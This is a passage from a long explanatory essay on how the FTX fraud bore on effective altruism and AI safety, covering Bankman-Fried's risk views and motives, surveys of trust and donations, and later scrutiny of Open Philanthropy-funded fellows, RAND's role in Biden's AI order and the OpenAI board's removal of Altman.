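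Bankman-Fried may still have been consistent, because a person who values every dollar equally can prefer a tiny chance of a vast fortune, even knowing that ruin is almost certain. The Kelly rule suits people who want to be reliably better off in the long run. Whether a donor should follow it depends on how quickly extra money stops being useful.

### Whether donors should be risk-neutral

Bankman-Fried answered the Kelly rule by arguing that if trillions are already available for doing good, one donor's gains and losses hardly change the total, so even someone maximising the logarithm of that total should be nearly risk-neutral. This is right for a small donor to a large cause. If one of a thousand donors to a malaria charity loses everything, the charity's funding will hardly change.

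But FTX's founders were large donors, with about $16.5 billion of the movement's $46 billion in mid-2021. If there is a trillion dollars of other money, his formula favours staking that whole fortune on double or nothing whenever the chance of winning is above about 50.4%. If there is only the other donors' $30 billion, the chance must be above about 59%, so he should have turned down a 51% bet. The case for caution is stronger in AI safety, which was a much smaller field than effective altruism as a whole.

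Wiblin later accepted much of this. The description of his April 2022 episode had called it rational for a donor to prefer a 10% chance of $15 billion to a certain $1 billion. After the collapse he wrote that he would lean towards the certain billion, because a foundation with $15 billion would swamp the neglected fields Bankman-Fried cared about and fund mediocre projects. He also regretted not asking about outcomes worse than zero. People who build organisations and careers around a large donor are worse off if the money vanishes than if it had never been promised.

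The outcome of FTX's collapse was far worse than zero, because its customers bore the losses. Bankman-Fried's approach to risk was therefore mistaken even by the standard of expected value, at least for a donor of his size. Still, a leading effective altruist organisation had broadcast an approving account of a similar approach seven months before FTX failed.

### Ends and means

A risk-neutral donor can gamble honestly with his own fortune. Haghani and White stress that Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk did not justify fraud or the misuse of clients' money. He also had to believe that good ends could excuse theft before he went from reckless betting to stealing.

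Effective altruists had warned against that belief before 2022. The Centre for Effective Altruism's guiding principles included integrity. In 2017 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, of 80,000 Hours, advised that taking a seriously harmful job for the greater good is a mistake in the vast majority of cases. Toby Ord warned in *The Precipice* (2020) that people feel justified in doing whatever it takes when the stakes are high, and that one person acting without integrity could stain the whole cause.

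Utilitarians also have reasons to oppose fraud. Fraud harms its victims, and if it is discovered, it discredits whatever the money paid for. People who stand to gain from a fraud are also bad at estimating the chance of discovery. Utilitarians since John Stuart Mill have therefore often recommended following ordinary rules against lying and stealing, even when breaking them seems likely to do more good in a particular case. What happened at FTX supports this advice, because the Future Fund committed only a small fraction of what customers lost, and the scandal hurt the causes the fund had supported.

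This reply rests on a forecast, so someone confident of escaping detection can run the same calculation and get a different answer. Judge Kaplan thought Bankman-Fried had done that. At the sentencing, Kaplan described a man weighing "the cost of getting caught, discounted by probability or improbability" against the gain, according to Coinage's *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years*. Bankman-Fried's lawyer had told the court that his client made decisions "with math in his head" and without malice. A prosecutor answered that, in that case, Bankman-Fried would do it again if he thought the mathematics justified it, Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reported.

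Sceptics add that the movement's written rules did not restrain its most famous donor. People also learn what a movement values from whom it praises, and 80,000 Hours had held Bankman-Fried up as a model of an ambitious career. It withdrew that endorsement on 17 November 2022, after FTX filed for bankruptcy. This is a fair criticism of how the movement talked about risk. It is less convincing about dishonesty, because his admirers praised his willingness to risk failure and did not know he was risking customers' deposits.

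### Faulting the method

Some philosophers had objected to effective altruism well before FTX failed. *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (Crary, 2021) traces the movement's approach back to consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Some effective altruists say that members need not be consequentialists, but Crary replies that the movement's leading organisations have in practice relied on consequentialist ideas. She also considers their talk of doing the "most good" confused. She thinks the movement owes its success mainly to how well it fits political and economic institutions that cause some of the harms it addresses. She calls it "a straightforward example of moral corruption", while accepting that many of its members are sincere.

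On this view, a rule against fraud would not fix the main fault, because a movement that treats a trader's fortune chiefly as a source of donations would still have little reason to ask whether the business should exist. Crary also noticed that animal advocates often muted their objections to effective altruism for fear of alienating funders. FTX's grantees had similar reasons to keep quiet about its founder.

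But her essay did not predict theft, and it would apply equally to a movement whose richest donor had been honest. The fraud is therefore weak evidence for her argument.

### What the trial showed about motive

The best evidence for a direct link is Caroline Ellison's testimony. *Caroline Ellison’s latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes* (Weiss, 2023) reports that she told the jury Bankman-Fried thought only maximising utility mattered, and that rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit into that framework. She said his views gradually influenced hers, and that when she joined Alameda she would not have believed she would one day send lenders false balance sheets or take customers' money.

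Ellison had an incentive to blame Bankman-Fried's philosophy for her own change of character, because she was hoping for a shorter sentence. Her account is still believable, because it matches his public statements about utilitarianism. It also suggests that his version was unusual, since she contrasted him with utilitarians who do keep such rules.

Bankman-Fried may not have got his utilitarian views from effective altruism. Cowen described his mother, Barbara Fried, as a well-known consequentialist. In a letter to the judge, quoted by Fortune (2024), she wrote that utilitarianism resonated with what he "had already come to believe on his own" and gave him a more systematic way to think and a community of like-minded people online. She was asking for mercy, so she was not a neutral witness, but she had no obvious reason to play down the movement's influence. That influence is clearer in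 his plan of earning to give and in the colleagues who trusted him because they shared it.

In *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum*, prosecutors Williams, Kudla and colleagues (2024) attributed the fraud to the ordinary motives of greed, hubris and ambition. They pointed to luxury property, a Super Bowl advertisement, a basketball arena named after FTX and political donations that bought access to leaders. Bankman-Fried thought he might become president and the world's first trillionaire. His own lawyers, Mukasey, Young and colleagues (2024), cited letters in *Samuel Bankman-Fried's Sentencing Memorandum* from people who knew him. The letters said that he wore ragged T-shirts and had given away most of his pay as an intern, long before FTX existed.

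These accounts are more compatible than either side allowed. Someone convinced that he knows best how to improve the world has a reason to want great wealth and power. The prosecutors themselves accused Bankman-Fried of a "callous belief that he could put their money to better use", which is close to what critics say about effective altruism.

How the money was spent does not establish whether effective altruist ideas contributed to the fraud. Even if customers' deposits had paid for every Future Fund grant, the grants would account for less than 3% of the missing $8 billion. Far more went into investments. Ellison testified that in 2021 Bankman-Fried wanted Alameda to put $3 billion into speculative start-ups and asked her to model the effect, according to Michigan Public (2023). He might have wanted this out of greed or because he was a risk-neutral donor who planned to invest now and give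 later.

Owners of failing firms often take bigger gambles because their creditors will bear most of the extra losses. That could explain why Bankman-Fried used customer deposits to repay lenders in June 2022. It does not explain 2021, when cryptocurrency prices were high and, according to prosecutors, he was already choosing to spend more of his customers' money. His taste for risk is a better explanation for that year. Weak controls made the spending possible whatever his motives, because nobody at FTX or Alameda could stop him.

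The jury did not have to decide whether effective altruist ideas contributed to the fraud. Prosecutors called effective altruism irrelevant to criminal intent and asked for an instruction that a wish to do good is no defence to fraud (Schwartz, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried prosecutors want to make sure jurors know effective altruism is*). Before the trial, Judge Kaplan had barred Bankman-Fried from telling jurors about his philanthropy. Kaplan later allowed such evidence for a proper purpose, but not to suggest that a generous man was unlikely to commit crimes (CryptoSlate, *Judge Kaplan allows charitable contributions to be admitted*). The conviction therefore establishes that Bankman-Fried deliberately deceived people, but not why he did so.

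Ellison was recalling Bankman-Fried's general beliefs. Private messages from 2021 or 2022 would be much stronger evidence if they showed him justifying the use of customer deposits by the good the money would do. His best-known message on the subject suggests that ethics did not motivate him. In November 2022 he agreed with a journalist that the "ethics stuff" was "mostly a front", according to Futurism. But he wrote that days after losing his fortune, and he was by then a proven liar.

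As a rough comparison, the heads of Celsius and Terraform Labs, two cryptocurrency companies that also failed in 2022, later pleaded guilty to fraud, and neither had a comparable tie to effective altruism. Fraud on this scale therefore does not require a moral theory. Bankman-Fried might well have committed fraud without one, though his theory probably made it easier for him to justify and for Ellison to go along with.

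## What surveys and donation figures show about trust

The FTX fraud led many effective altruists to lose trust in the movement's leaders. Most of the public knew too little about effective altruism for FTX to change their opinion of it. Pledges and donations also fell, though some of the decline began before FTX failed.

### Members in the weeks after the collapse

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, runs the EA Survey, a regular questionnaire for effective altruists. The 2022 survey was already open when FTX failed. In December, Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) added questions about the collapse, which 1,312 people answered. Of these, 1,012 were among the 3,567 people who completed the main survey, and 300 used a separate link, according to *FTX Community Response Survey Results*.

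Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community from 1 to 10 and tried to recall how they would have rated it at the start of November. Average satisfaction had fallen by about half a point, and the median had fallen from 8 to 7. Among the 951 people who gave both ratings, satisfaction fell for 43%, stayed the same for 53% and rose for 4%. Two-thirds of those whose satisfaction fell had lowered their rating by only one point. This breakdown comes from a comment on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), a summary of early surveys introduced by Ben West, then CEA's interim managing director.

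Members disagreed about whether half a point was a lot. One commenter had only seen averages between about 7 and 9.5 on this kind of scale, because people who are very unhappy with a community seldom stay to answer its surveys. On that view, half a point is a large part of the usual range.

Other questions asked more directly about trust.

| What respondents reported in December 2022 | Share |
|---|---|
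| FTX gave them concerns about central organisations such as CEA and Open Philanthropy | 58% |
| FTX gave them concerns about the community and its norms | 55% |
| FTX gave them concerns about the leaders of the central organisations | 48% |
| They wanted the community to "look very different as a result of this crisis" | 39% |
| They were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism publicly | 38% |
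| They had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leadership | 31% |
| FTX gave them concerns about the movement's principles or philosophy | 25% |

The question about leaders excluded employees of FTX and Alameda, so the 31% had lost trust in leaders who did not work at either company. Members were much more likely to blame institutions than ideas, and 66% disagreed that FTX had given them concerns about the movement's principles. Because they had chosen those principles, they were not neutral judges of whether the ideas had contributed to the fraud.

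The survey closed on 1 January 2023, two months before TIME reported that leaders had received warnings about Bankman-Fried in 2018. Trust may well have fallen further by the spring. Any later change is harder to attribute to FTX because the movement had other scandals early that year, including a row over an offensive old email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and revelations of sexual misconduct.

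People who gave more priority to longtermist causes, including AI risk, reported fewer concerns about the crisis and more trust in Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. The crisis may therefore have done less damage among the members most likely to work on AI safety. But Rethink Priorities found no significant difference between groups in how far satisfaction fell, and longtermists may have had a higher opinion of these organisations before the crisis.

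### Later surveys of members

A year later, Rethink Priorities surveyed 398 people recruited by email and through the EA Forum. The table shows their satisfaction alongside other results from 2020 to 2024.

| When members answered | Average satisfaction out of 10 | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.26 | Main EA Survey |
| 2022 | 7.16 | Main EA Survey, before and after the collapse |
| Late 2022 | 6.99 | Responses from after the collapse only |
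| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 | Follow-up with 398 people |
| 2024 | 7.11 | Main EA Survey, with 2,078 people |

The main surveys, on their own, understate the drop in trust after FTX failed. They suggest almost no change, but the average in *EA Survey 2022* includes many people who answered before the failure. The apparent recovery in 2024 is also uncertain, because the follow-up survey was small and reached people through fewer channels than the main one.

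A bigger problem is that people who leave a movement rarely answer its surveys. Suppose 100 members have an average satisfaction of 7.2, and ten who would each have answered 3 leave. The average among the remaining 90 rises to about 7.7, even though none of them has become more satisfied. The 2024 survey had 42% fewer respondents than the 2022 one. Some of the missing people had probably left the movement, but others may have been tired of surveys or not seen the invitation.

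New members also raise the average. In 2024, people who had joined that year rated their satisfaction at 7.55 on average, while those involved since before 2010 rated theirs at 6.25. Long-standing members were also less satisfied before FTX, so the scandal does not explain the whole gap. Still, the average could remain steady even if people who were involved in 2022 had a lasting loss of trust.

In 2024, about 86% of respondents thought they were likely to remain in the community for another three years, and fewer than 5% thought it unlikely. These figures, too, exclude everyone who had already left.

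Memory is also unreliable. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* compared the answers some people gave in late 2022 with what they remembered a year later. They recalled their satisfaction shortly after the collapse as 6.9, but at the time they had given 7.4. They may have been thinking of a low point some weeks later, when more details were known. This casts some doubt on the half-point drop in the first survey, which also relied on memory, though only over a few weeks. The main 2022 survey provides better evidence for that drop, because people who answered after the collapse were less satisfied than those who answered before it, at every level of involvement.

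By the end of 2023, trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had fallen further, although most respondents still trusted both. CEA was clearly less trusted than Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, the other two organisations in the survey. About 41% of respondents agreed that the movement had "a vacuum of leadership", and 46% wanted it to change more than it already had because of FTX.

By then, of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 22% named the way the movement chose its causes as a very important reason, 20% named its leadership and 13% named FTX. The last two answers may overlap, because people who objected to the leaders may have been thinking of how they handled Bankman-Fried.

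The scandal had also made members who stayed warier of the movement's name. Rethink Priorities found that 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, but only 4% had stopped working on all such projects and 3% had stopped donating. An AI safety researcher who dropped the label might therefore have continued the same work.

### The public and students

Asking people whether they have heard of effective altruism gives misleading answers, because the words are familiar and many people say yes. In 2023 the polling firm YouGov found that 22% of Americans said they were familiar with it, and 81% of those approved. Rethink Priorities tested such claims in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) by asking people to explain the term. It estimated that about 3% had really heard of effective altruism, or about 1% by a stricter standard. The survey also included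 an invented term, "globally neutral advocacy", to identify people who claim to know any plausible phrase.

For *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, Rethink Priorities surveyed 6,130 Americans in April 2022, before FTX collapsed. Its later polls, up to October 2023, showed no dramatic rise in awareness, even though newspapers had written about Bankman-Fried's philanthropy for months.

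In early 2025 Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults. About 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed the same of an invented term. Real awareness was again 1–2%. FTX (16%) and Bankman-Fried (20%) were much better known, though both figures had fallen slightly since the previous summer. Most Americans who knew of the fraud had therefore never heard of the movement and could not have blamed it.

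Among people who knew of effective altruism, 65–70% had a positive view and 20–28% a negative one. Those who had also heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 for those who had not. This difference is some of the best evidence that FTX harmed the movement's reputation, but only about a hundred people in a sample of this size would know of effective altruism. People who had heard of FTX also probably read more news, including criticism of the movement unrelated to fraud.

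In another of these surveys, nine people mentioned FTX when asked to explain effective altruism. All nine disliked the movement, and they were more than half of the informed respondents who disliked it. Mentioning a scandal counted as proof that someone had heard of effective altruism, which would make the informed group look somewhat more hostile than it was.

Rethink Priorities also read a short description of effective altruism to people who did not know of it. About 57% liked the idea, 36% were neutral and 7% disliked it. Among Democrats, 67% were favourable, compared with 50% of Republicans. The description did not mention FTX, so these answers are weak evidence of how the same people would react to learning that the founder of FTX had been the movement's most famous donor.

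Surveys of students gave similar results. Of 233 students interviewed between November 2022 and February 2023 who had heard of effective altruism, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. The interviewers had asked what the term meant and where the students had first heard it. A commenter on *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* pointed out that a student who had heard of the movement in 2021 and thought less of it after the collapse might not mention FTX in answer to either question. In May 2023, organisers of university groups rated their worry about their group's image on campus at 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect from it.

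More recent polling is more limited. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped to inspire effective altruism, cites The Economist as reporting in October 2026 that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it. He does not give the percentage. The claim fits the 2025 survey, but the number of people familiar with the movement has probably risen since the Trump administration began attacking it. Nolan and Forlini report a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, but this result does not measure trust in the people who had warned them about it.

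### Pledges, donations and participation

People's behaviour after the collapse is in some ways better evidence of trust than their survey answers. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) compiles publicly available data up to September 2023. Several of the measures changed direction within weeks of the bankruptcy.

| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers to the movement's newsletter | Up 289 a month | Down 153 a month |
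| New Giving What We Can pledges | 2022 rate | About 70% lower in 2023 |
| Donors using EA Funds | More than a year earlier in every month since 2017 | 10–20% fewer than a year earlier |
| Logged-in users of the EA Forum | Up 143% in the year to October 2022 | Unchanged in the year to August 2023 |

EA Funds is a platform for giving to pooled funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund. Its number of donors usually rose by about 36% between November and December, when people make year-end gifts, but in 2022 it rose by 6%.

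The amount donors gave is weaker evidence about trust. In the first nine months of 2023, donations through EA Funds were 23% lower than in the same months of 2022 and 57% lower than in 2021. These figures imply that donations had already fallen by about 44% between those months of 2021 and 2022, before anyone outside FTX knew of the fraud. Falling share and cryptocurrency prices are the obvious explanation for that earlier drop. Luke Freeman, who ran Giving What We Can, said that large gifts had shrunk from early 2022 and that many of his larger donors had made their money in technology or finance.

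The number of donors is a better guide to trust than the amount donated, because a fund's income can halve when one rich donor loses money, even if that donor keeps giving. The number of donors grew throughout the market fall of 2022 and began to shrink only in December. FTX is therefore more likely to explain the loss of donors than most of the fall in the amount donated since 2021.

Freeman thought the analysis exaggerated the fall in pledges, although he agreed that FTX had done more damage than most members realised. Pledges rise and fall with publicity, and MacAskill's book had brought a lot of it in the summer of 2022, so some decline was likely afterwards. But Giving What We Can's daily figures also showed a sharp drop in mid-November, which is hard to attribute to fading publicity or share prices.

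Part of that drop came from lawyers' caution. Effective Ventures, which then housed Giving What We Can, made it pause its year-end campaigns as part of the legal response to FTX. FTX therefore caused these lost pledges indirectly, through a decision by Effective Ventures' board, and they don't show whether people who missed the campaigns still trusted the movement. Freeman also found that existing members and well-known supporters had become less willing to recommend the pledge, which worried him more than public opinion did.

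80,000 Hours did better. Its website visits, newsletter sign-ups and applications for careers advice dipped in the first half of 2023 but recovered in the third quarter. A staff member attributed much of the dip to a cut in marketing at the end of 2022, and thought the movement was returning to normal growth after an unusually good year. That explanation fits the newsletter less well, because it had grown steadily for more than two years before it began to shrink.

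Between 2022 and 2023, attendance at the movement's main conferences rose in London and fell in the San Francisco area. These changes are difficult to interpret because organisers had changed venues and, in California, the time of year, and had less money for travel. Overall attendance at CEA's conferences fell in both 2023 and 2024.

### The recovery since 2025

According to CEA, participation in its programmes was still declining at the start of 2025. By the end of the year, the number of participants had grown by 20–25%, well above the target of 7.5–10%, ending what CEA described as two years of moderate decline. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that the growth did not require more spending.

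CEA counts people at several levels of involvement, from casual contact to deep commitment, and reports similar growth at each, so it is less likely that advertising merely brought in casual visitors. But the figures cover only CEA's own programmes, which may be no larger than before FTX despite growing by 20–25%. If participation had fallen by 10% in each of the two previous years, for example, growth of 23% would only have returned it to its old level. CEA had also chosen not to prioritise growth in 2024, which may have caused some of the decline it reversed.

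EAN, the movement's Dutch organisation, reports a steeper rise. Its introductory programme received about 100 applications a quarter in 2025, compared with about 93 in all of 2024. EAN had set out to attract more website visitors and get more of them to apply, so the rise may reflect better recruitment as well as any recovery in trust.

The growth seems to have continued into 2026. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zach Robinson, who now runs CEA, cited attendance at a New York conference that October and said, "We're on an up right now." He thought the political attacks had made people curious about the movement. A larger audience can include critics as well as supporters, and we cannot tell from attendance whether those who left in 2023 have come back.

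### The effect on AI safety

All these figures describe effective altruism as a whole, and AI safety may have fared differently. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and over the next year far more people became interested in AI and its dangers. An AI safety organisation could therefore have lost trust because of FTX and still received more applications than before. For example, if the new interest would have raised applications by 40% but distrust put off a fifth of all would-be applicants, applications would still have risen by 12%.

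A commenter on *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* made a similar point about the whole movement. Someone who knew in September 2022 how much public interest in AI would grow would have expected effective altruism to grow too, so there might have been a substantial loss even if numbers were flat in 2023.

Fundraisers' impressions suggest that specific causes suffered less than the movement itself. In mid-2023, people raising money for Effective Ventures' projects said that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about paying to build up the movement, while a few others had increased their gifts to make up for the loss of FTX's funding. One organisation reported more interest from donors than before, possibly because longtermist causes had become better known. The best guess in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* was that fundraising for particular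 causes had hardly changed, apart from the loss of FTX's own money. This evidence was anecdotal and left out donors who never contacted the fundraisers.

For a safety organisation, the opinions of a few thousand AI researchers, officials and potential donors matter more than the general public's. These people are also much more likely to have heard of both effective altruism and FTX. West had been told that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by the scandal. He found this plausible, but suspected that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimated how closely their colleagues followed the movement's troubles.

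When a reader asked about machine learning researchers and the San Francisco technology industry, West said he knew of no plans to study their views. He thought such a study would be useful because people had competing theories about how AI safety projects should present themselves to AI researchers.

None of the surveys described above isolates the scandals' effect on trust in AI safety organisations. An experimenter could give randomly chosen groups of AI researchers or officials the same description of a safety organisation, and tell only some groups that effective altruist donors fund it. Any difference in trust would come from that information, but it could reflect dislike of the movement's ideas or wealth as easily as memories of fraud. To separate these, the experimenter would need another group that is told about the donors and also reads about FTX.

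## Scrutiny of safety organisations' funders, 2023 to 2025

After FTX collapsed, AI safety organisations depended mainly on money from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. Nobody accused either man of fraud. But ChatGPT had made AI an urgent subject in Washington, and reporters looked into who was advising politicians about it and found that Open Philanthropy had funded many of the advisers. Critics who had asked what Bankman-Fried wanted in return for his donations began to ask the same about the field's other donors.

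### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico published the first of several articles by Brendan Bordelon on Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's work on AI rules, relied chiefly on three other senators, each of whom had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed that the government license AI developers, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

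The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* explains that Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helps them find one- or two-year placements. The arrangement is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay the salaries of people working in government.

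Some of Politico's sources feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from rules that would constrain technology companies now. Others worried about licensing, including Deborah Raji, an AI researcher quoted in The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*. She argued that only a few large companies could cope with a licensing scheme, so it would protect them from competitors. Open Philanthropy had funded one of those companies, OpenAI, and Moskovitz owned shares in another, Anthropic.

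Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and that Open Philanthropy had no say in choosing, training or placing its fellows. He said Horizon's founders had first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity. *Technology Policy Fellowship*, an old Open Philanthropy call for applications, describes much the same programme, with paid placements in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks from 2023. Horizon may have been independent when Politico wrote about it, but it had taken over a fellowship that Open Philanthropy started.

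Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked. It did not show that any fellow had changed a bill at a donor's request, and Congress never passed a licensing law. But a donor can have influence without giving instructions. If Open Philanthropy funds a programme that attracts people already worried about catastrophic risks, and a fellow is the only person in a senator's office who understands AI, the senator will hear a lot about those risks.

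Technology companies do this too, and with more money. Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other companies had helped pay for a different group of AI fellows in Congress. This makes Open Philanthropy's conduct look ordinary by Washington's standards. The complaint was about donor influence and had little to do with FTX. Critics thought the fellows' views on long-term risk made it worse, but the same objection would apply to a foundation with different beliefs.

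### RAND and President Biden's order on AI

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its fourth section required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and their safety test results. In December, Politico reported that staff at RAND, a large research institute that works mainly for the US government, had given the White House substantial drafts, especially for that section.

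Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million that year. It said the larger of two gifts, worth $10.5 million, was for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Matheny divided it among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research on emerging technology. He had worked in Biden's White House before joining RAND, and he sat on the board of Horizon, which placed some of its fellows at RAND.

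RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday responded that RAND's job was to research important subjects and share its research, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND also described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, and later said that Matheny himself had played no role. These statements are compatible with Politico's report if other RAND staff wrote the drafts. Officials often ask think tanks for help with technical rules, and the White House was free to reject what RAND sent.

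The order had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to work out how to test AI models for safety. That December, the House science committee wrote to NIST with concerns about how it was doing this and about its reliance on research from groups like RAND, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023). The committee's leaders from both parties signed the letter. They wanted to know how NIST would choose the outside organisations it funded, and they doubted the quality of some AI safety research, which they thought cited itself too much and had faced too little criticism from other experts. A safety researcher could share these concerns about scientific standards without objecting to Open Philanthropy.

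Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, was much more hostile. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, he argued that Biden's administration had used fears about misinformation to censor social media and now meant to control AI in the same way (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He asked RAND to explain its part in the order, name everyone who had worked on it, and list staff paid by another organisation since January 2021.

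Cruz's best evidence was that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee the month before Biden signed it. This suggests that RAND's ideas were influential, but it does not show whether the White House took them from RAND or had already settled on them, or whether RAND would have recommended something else without Open Philanthropy's money.

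Cruz also made factual mistakes. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, but nearly all its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic, but Matheny had left it in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest. The underlying worry was reasonable, because for most of 2023 Matheny headed an institute advising the government on AI rules while also helping to oversee a company those rules would cover. But Cruz's main complaint was about free speech and the Biden administration, and his argument did not involve FTX.

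Open Philanthropy kept giving to RAND. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records a $6 million gift made after July 2024, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order.

The accusations about Biden-era policy continued for years. Ben Buchanan, an academic who advised Biden on AI, told the Washington Examiner for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* that he had followed every legal and ethical rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had hired AI experts under the same 1970 law. The Examiner also reports that in 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid appearing to have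 a conflict of interest. He would no longer profit personally from the shares, but the charity would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, a year after FTX's bankruptcy, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

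Two of the four OpenAI directors who voted to remove Sam Altman had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. The venture capitalist David Sacks said on his podcast that the affair would "put the nail in the coffin of the EA movement", a prediction that All-In Predictions (2025) records and also links to the collapse of FTX. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, wrote in *Effective obfuscation* (2023) that people outside Silicon Valley had first heard of effective altruism through Bankman-Fried's rise and fall, and then through the split at OpenAI. People who knew only these two events might well see the movement as a source of disasters.

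Fear of AI seemed a plausible motive for the directors' actions. Toner had recently co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Altman had objected to it. During the crisis she reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission.

Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days between Altman's removal and his return, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI's new board and concluded in March 2024 that the previous board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

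Toner gave examples that May, saying that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The last example concerns safety, but her objection was that the board could not rely on what Altman told it.

Documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI support the same conclusion. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four directors, testified in October 2025 about a 52-page memo he had sent the others that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever had also written a second memo about OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The judge who ordered him to hand it over said the board had reviewed it before firing Altman, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce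 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025).

The complaint against effective altruism was about its ideas, and the evidence for that complaint is weak. Neither Sutskever nor the fourth director, Adam D'Angelo, was known as an effective altruist, and the vote to remove Altman would have failed without them. Effective altruism may have made Toner and McCauley more willing to put the company at risk, since they cared more about OpenAI's stated mission than about its value to investors. But OpenAI's rules required directors to put the mission first. Karnofsky had left the board in 2021, so Open Philanthropy's grant gave its donors no vote on whether to remove Altman.

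### The academic critics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, connected FTX with AI safety funding earlier than most. In a Wired essay on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, she argued that Bankman-Fried and a few other rich men had used their money to turn a fringe concern into a research field. She wrote that prizes, student groups and well-paid jobs drew young researchers towards imagined future systems and away from the people existing systems were already harming.

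Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the argument in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, among them transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which the article traces to twentieth-century eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that people who want to build artificial general intelligence (a system able to do almost any mental task) and people who fear it share the same picture of the future and often the same donors, so both groups keep money flowing into its development. They also object that engineers cannot properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined purpose to test it against, as a bridge or a drug does. They would rather researchers built systems for specific tasks.

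In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that the field's online forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions reinforce one another. Someone might read about AI risk on a forum, get advice from 80,000 Hours, enter a contest funded by an effective altruist donor, and then take a job judging the next applicants. Such a person may never have had to persuade anyone outside the community. These outside researchers were describing the "echo chamber" that Karnofsky had worried about in 2016.

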